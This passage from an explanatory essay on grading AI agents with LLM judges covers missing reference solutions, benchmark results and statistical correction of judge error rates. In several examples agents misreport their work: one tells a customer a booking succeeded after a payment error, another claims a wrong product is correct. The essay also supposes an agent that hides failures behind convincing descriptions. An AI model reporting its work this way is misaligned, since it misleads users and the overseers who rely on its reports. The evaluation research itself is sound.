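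Im's weighted figures imply that the policy lowered Sol's balanced accuracy from 73% to 63%. Without the policy, Sol passed about 77% of the runs the agent handled correctly and failed about 70% of the others. With it, Sol failed all of the incorrect runs but passed only 26% of the correct ones, a loss that outweighed the gain. An ideal judge could have ignored the policy and kept the higher accuracy.

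Im describes Sol as over-strict but doesn't establish why. Perhaps the policy contains many conditions, and Sol failed agents whenever the run didn't clearly show that they had met each one. A judge this strict would be useful for finding runs a person should check, but not for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

It is also possible that some of Sol's objections were valid. The two annotators had trouble agreeing on policy compliance, so they settled on a narrower rule that an agent complied if the final state was acceptable, even if it had corrected mistakes along the way. Even then, they agreed on only 74% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.31. Under that rule, the agent that skips the fare check could count as compliant, so a judge that failed the agent could be marked wrong against Im's labels.

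## Why references are usually missing, and what can replace them

Im could compare a policy, an answer key and a single fact from that key because τ²-bench has an answer key for every task. Real customer requests don't come with answer keys, and references are rare for several other reasons.

### The request comes before the solution

People usually give a task to an agent because they haven't worked out the steps themselves. If the airline already had the right list of calls for the customer who wants to fly on Saturday, it could run the list without an agent.

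Software testers have the same difficulty and call it the oracle problem. They can easily run a program on a new input, but someone has to know what the correct output would be. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr et al., 2015) reviews ways around this. One is to check how two outputs relate to each other. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.37 can still check that a program gives the same value for 0.37 and π − 0.37. A developer could do something similar by sending the flight change to a test system in two wordings. At least one run is probably wrong if the two bookings differ, but matching bookings could still contain the same mistake.

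Verma and colleagues avoid the problem of missing references by writing the solution first. Their software starts from a business domain, generates tools for it, writes pseudocode that links the tools, and then generates a user request to match. This gives every request a reference, but the requests don't come from people who needed the tasks done.

Checking the result afterwards isn't always possible either. A benchmark can reset its database after a test, but Quinn and colleagues note that a live system can't. Nobody should issue a real refund or place a real order just to test whether an agent handles it correctly.

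### Expert time, changing data and closed systems

A company could pay experts to solve a sample of requests, but this is slow. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' runs on 305 desktop computer tasks. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the project took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 16 per task. Writing a reference is a different job, but it also requires working through the task and checking the result.

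One expert per task may not be enough. In *AgentVidBench*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions that require an agent to search through a video. Two people who hadn't seen the answer then solved each one. Their review flagged 22 questions and led to seven corrected answers.

Code that checks the end state makes grading easy, but someone has to write a new check for each task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the need for new checks as the reason that tests of phone agents increasingly use LLM judges.

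References also go out of date. The third call in the flight-change reference books flight 214, so it fails when that flight is full. *AJ-Bench* leaves out shopping and travel tasks because links, prices and ratings change too quickly for a repeatable test. Lù and colleagues had to replace the search engine where their agents started some tasks, because its homepage blocked automated browsers. A reference that began with a search there would have failed at the first call.

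Longer tasks have more correct solutions, so each reference covers a smaller share of them. The tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* have 9.2 subgoals on average. If an agent had to complete nine subgoals in a fixed order but could do each in two ways, there would be $2^9 = 512$ correct sequences. If it could also complete them in any order, there would be about 186 million.

Verma and colleagues invented their tasks because company data is closed. To use real tasks, they would have needed a company's tool definitions, a system for replaying the calls, and an independent way to confirm that the calls were right. Outsiders rarely have all three. Companies can test judges on their own data. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with runs from a data agent at Snowflake. Its judges agreed with human grades 82% of the time on a three-point scale, but other researchers can't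 check the result because the runs are internal.

### Tasks with references are easier to specify

Because of these obstacles, tasks with references tend to be short, stable and clearly worded. Verma and colleagues' references contain two to five calls, while agents in the Apple study took about 28 to 50 steps per task.

Benchmark designers then remove more of the awkward cases. *AJ-Bench* drops tasks with ambiguous descriptions, subjective requirements or unstable screens, along with file and database tasks that agents find too hard. *OSWorld-Pro* includes long tasks but leaves out those with unclear goals and those whose subgoals don't depend on one another. Tasks with independent subgoals have the most correct routes. But for its deep-search questions, *AJ-Bench* kept only those with no single right answer, to test judges that look for evidence.

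An upper bound measured on tasks with references may therefore not hold for the tasks people actually give to agents. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 runs, the reference matched 40% of the correct runs, and the best use of it raised accuracy by 4.8 points. If it matches a share $m$ of the correct runs, the gain is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 \times m = 0.12\,m$$

because 60% of the runs are correct and a match helps only with the 20% of those that the judge would otherwise fail. On longer tasks where only 5% of correct runs match, the gain falls to 0.6 points.

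A judge probably makes more mistakes on long tasks, though, so a reference would have more to correct. Verma and colleagues found that the reference helped more on hard requests, but those requests kept the same short references, so the result doesn't show what happens when a task has many more correct routes.

### How judges do on web and phone tasks

On web tasks with no reference, GPT-4o was the most precise of the judges Lù and colleagues tested. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but 30.2% of the runs it passed had failed. The official rule-based scorers were much stricter, and only 16.2% of the runs they passed had failed. The table shows how this difference affects agents' success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites.

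| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules underestimate every agent's success rate, and the judge overestimates it. The errors also vary enough between agents to change their ranking. Experts found that GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's, but the rules and the judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

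The judge wrongly passed some runs because it relied on what the agent wrote. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim.

Newer judges do much better on phone tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 Android apps and had two to four people label each one. About 53% of the runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would agree with the labels about 53% of the time. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, agreement with the labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, with the highest from Gemini 3 Flash using a plain prompt and 48 screenshots from the run. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, so this judge was about as reliable as one more annotator. The comparison slightly favors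 the judge, because it was compared with final labels that the annotators had settled by discussion, while the annotators were compared with each other.

The newer models probably explain part of the improvement. Lù and colleagues' judging method reached 89.3% when Wang, Gu and colleagues adapted it to phones and used it with Gemini 3 Flash.

Rule-based scoring also did better on tasks from AndroidWorld, where the built-in checker agreed with people 94.6% of the time. The checker reads the phone's state, while many of the web scorers compare the text of an answer. Fixed rules can avoid under-reporting success, but only if someone writes good ones.

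The same study gives a rough idea of how much worse an agent performs when it is trained without a checker. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained one agent with rewards from the AndroidWorld checker and others with rewards from three LLM judges. The first succeeded on 54.6% of easy tasks, and the others on 39.9% to 45.4%. However, the same checker graded the final test, which favoured the agent trained on it.

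Judges built on different models also make different mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues counted the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. There were 30 false fails and 18 false passes with GPT-5 mini, compared with 7 false fails and 71 false passes with Qwen2.5-VL.

### Milestones and rubrics

Milestones specify what an agent must achieve, as a reference would, without prescribing the steps. Im's check on whether a task requires any database change is a very simple example. An and colleagues wrote more detailed milestones for their video questions, with three to seven per question. A person first noted how to find the answer, such as by looking at a laptop screen at 2:13. The team then turned each note into a description of the evidence, in this case a close-up in which the screen and the text on its frame are readable.

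This removed most of the details that could lead a judge to penalise an agent for taking another route. Timestamps and similar details appeared in 85 of the 100 original explanations but in one of the 100 sets of milestones. An and colleagues also had an LLM judge score the same runs with each kind of reference. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.762, which the researchers take as evidence that the milestones preserve the essential information. But the correlation doesn't show which scores are more accurate, and a judge that mostly ignored its reference would also give similar scores both times.

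Writing milestones doesn't save expert time, because someone still has to solve the task first. A rubric, which is a list of grading criteria, can take less expert time because one rubric can cover many tasks. It gives the judge a general description of a good run, but not the steps that a particular task requires.

Quinn and colleagues built RubricForge, a system that learns a rubric from past runs. It starts with a generic rubric and has a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, use it to judge labelled runs from τ-bench. The system then revises the rubric using the model's wrong verdicts and the correct labels. With 111 labelled runs, it produced five criteria, including that the agent verified the order and used its tools without errors.

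On 62 new runs, 52 of which had failed, the learned rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6. In one of the three runs it newly caught, the booking tool had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The paper says the new rubric cuts false passes by about half, but a drop from 9 to 6 is only a third.

The paper is also wrong to treat the two rubrics' similar overall accuracy as a real near-tie and not a sign that the test was too small. The rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, which is too few for any difference to be statistically significant. With either rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 correct runs.

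Jia and colleagues wrote criteria by hand and gave them to separate judges for aspects such as plan quality, tool choice and logical consistency. On 59 runs in which agents answered research questions, the judges between them caught 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked. A single judge from an earlier study caught 154. Using several judges probably helps catch errors, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. When the plan-quality judge reported an error, it was right only 37% of the time, compared with 76% for the logical-consistency judge.

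### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge that can inspect the files or database after a run can see the end state, but without a reference it has to infer the correct end state from the request.

The average gain from inspection in *AJ-Bench* hides large differences between tasks. These are the F1 scores for the two models that the study tested both with and without tools:

| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
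|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Files | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Databases | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The file and database runs are split roughly evenly between successes and failures, so a judge that passed all of them would have an F1 score of about 0.67. GPT-5 mini scored no higher than that on databases and barely higher on files, even with tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the 0.67 score on both.

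This approach requires a working copy of the environment. *AJ-Bench* replays each run's actions to rebuild the final state and uses a separate cloud machine for each desktop run. Using a stronger model may be simpler, since Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored higher on average (0.75) than GPT-5 mini with them (0.72).

An airline could avoid the rebuilding by giving its judge read-only access to live bookings. The judge would have to check them soon after the run, because a correct run would look wrong if the customer changed her flight again the next day.

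### References drafted by a model

A model that can solve the task can write a reference at almost no cost. In Shi and colleagues' study, references from GPT-4o helped weaker LLM judges evaluate text, but the evidence for agent runs is less encouraging.

The phone study includes a judging method called A3, which has two versions. One shows the judge only the last screen. The other has the model list the subgoals that the task requires and then check the screenshots for each one. Here is how often each version agreed with people, compared with the plain prompt:

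| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, last screen only | 81.5% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| A3, model-written subgoals | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.7% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Plain prompt, 48 screenshots | 85.7% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 84.9% | 86.0% |

Judging with subgoals did better than judging from the last screen alone for three of the five models, although the judge also saw more screenshots with the subgoals. The plain prompt did better than the subgoals with every model, by 3.0 to 12.7 points. The table gives little reason to expect much from subgoals, but it doesn't prove that they did harm, since the methods differ in several ways.

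Human correction may make a model's draft more useful. In *OSWorld-Pro*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro divided each task into subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. Given these subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol was 94.1% accurate at judging whether an agent had completed each one, compared with 95.6% for a second human annotator. Judging all the tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents each, while the human labels would have cost over $300 per task at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

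The judge was much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 62 and the human annotator scored 92. The judge graded subgoals, so these results don't show how much the subgoals would help a judge that gives a single verdict on the whole run.

A draft can also come from an agent's run. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) records what an agent did and turns the record into a draft list of required checks, permitted sources and time limits. A person corrects the draft, and fixed code then grades later runs against it. The list doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions. For example, before an agent reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident, it must search the places where such reviews are kept, in any order.

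In one of Flynt's cases, two LLM judges scored an answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on. GroundEval scored the answer 0. The human review is essential because a draft based on a run that skipped the fare check would also leave out the check, unless the reviewer noticed the omission.

### Correcting the judge's average

If a team only needs to know how often its agent succeeds, it can leave the judge as it is and correct the total. This takes a sample of runs with human labels. The sample supplies ground truth about the judge's error rates, but it doesn't show which of the remaining verdicts are wrong, so it is little help in choosing runs for training. (Labels can also train a detector like Advani's, which does score individual runs.)

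Suppose an airline has 1,200 flight-change runs. People label a random 200 of them and find 120 correct and 80 incorrect. The judge passes 108 of the correct ones, so its sensitivity $q_1$ is 0.9. It fails 56 of the incorrect ones, so its specificity $q_0$ is 0.7. It passes 660 of the other 1,000 runs.

If $\theta$ is the true success rate, the judge passes 90% of the correct runs and 30% of the incorrect ones, so its expected pass rate is

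$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.66 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.60$$

The agent's success rate is therefore about 60%, not 66%.

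A simpler correction is to subtract the judge's overstatement in the labelled sample. There, the judge passed 132 runs when only 120 were correct, so it overstated the success rate by 6 points. Subtracting 6 from 66 also gives 60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average when the labelled runs are a random sample. PPI++, a refinement, starts from the human labels and weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are.

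All the corrected estimates are 60% here, but they differ in precision:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 66% | ±3 |
| Human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 60% | ±10 |
| Subtracting the average error | 60% | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.6 |

The raw pass rate has the smallest margin of error, but the true pass rate falls outside it. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, so a team would have done better to ignore the judge than to use this formula. PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 294 runs to get the same precision, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts save them from labeling about 94 more runs.

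In a more optimistic example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Their judge has the same error rates as this one but passes only 30% of the runs. That corresponds to a success rate of 0, so the formula cuts off the lower half of the interval. In the airline example, the interval is 20 points wide.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, because such corrections can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few labels. Even 15 labels would leave a margin of error of about 25 points on the human estimate in this example.

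The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the success rate changes. Suppose the airline releases a new version of the agent and the judge passes 72% of its runs. The formula gives (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 70%. Subtracting the old average error would give 66%, which is too low because the judge's average error depends on the mix of correct and incorrect runs.

But the formula is right only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new version describes its failures more convincingly, the judge might pass 50% of its incorrect runs instead of 30%. A pass rate of 72% would then mean a true success rate of 55%, so the airline would report an improvement from 60% to 70% when the agent had become worse.

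*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the comparison confidently favour the wrong model.

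A low value of $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is a problem even for a single agent, because the formula divides by it. The value is about 0.085 for the judge with the RubricForge rubric, so dividing by it would make any sampling error in the pass rate nearly 12 times as large. Fiedler recommends estimating the value separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, but this takes much of the labelling time that sharing would save.
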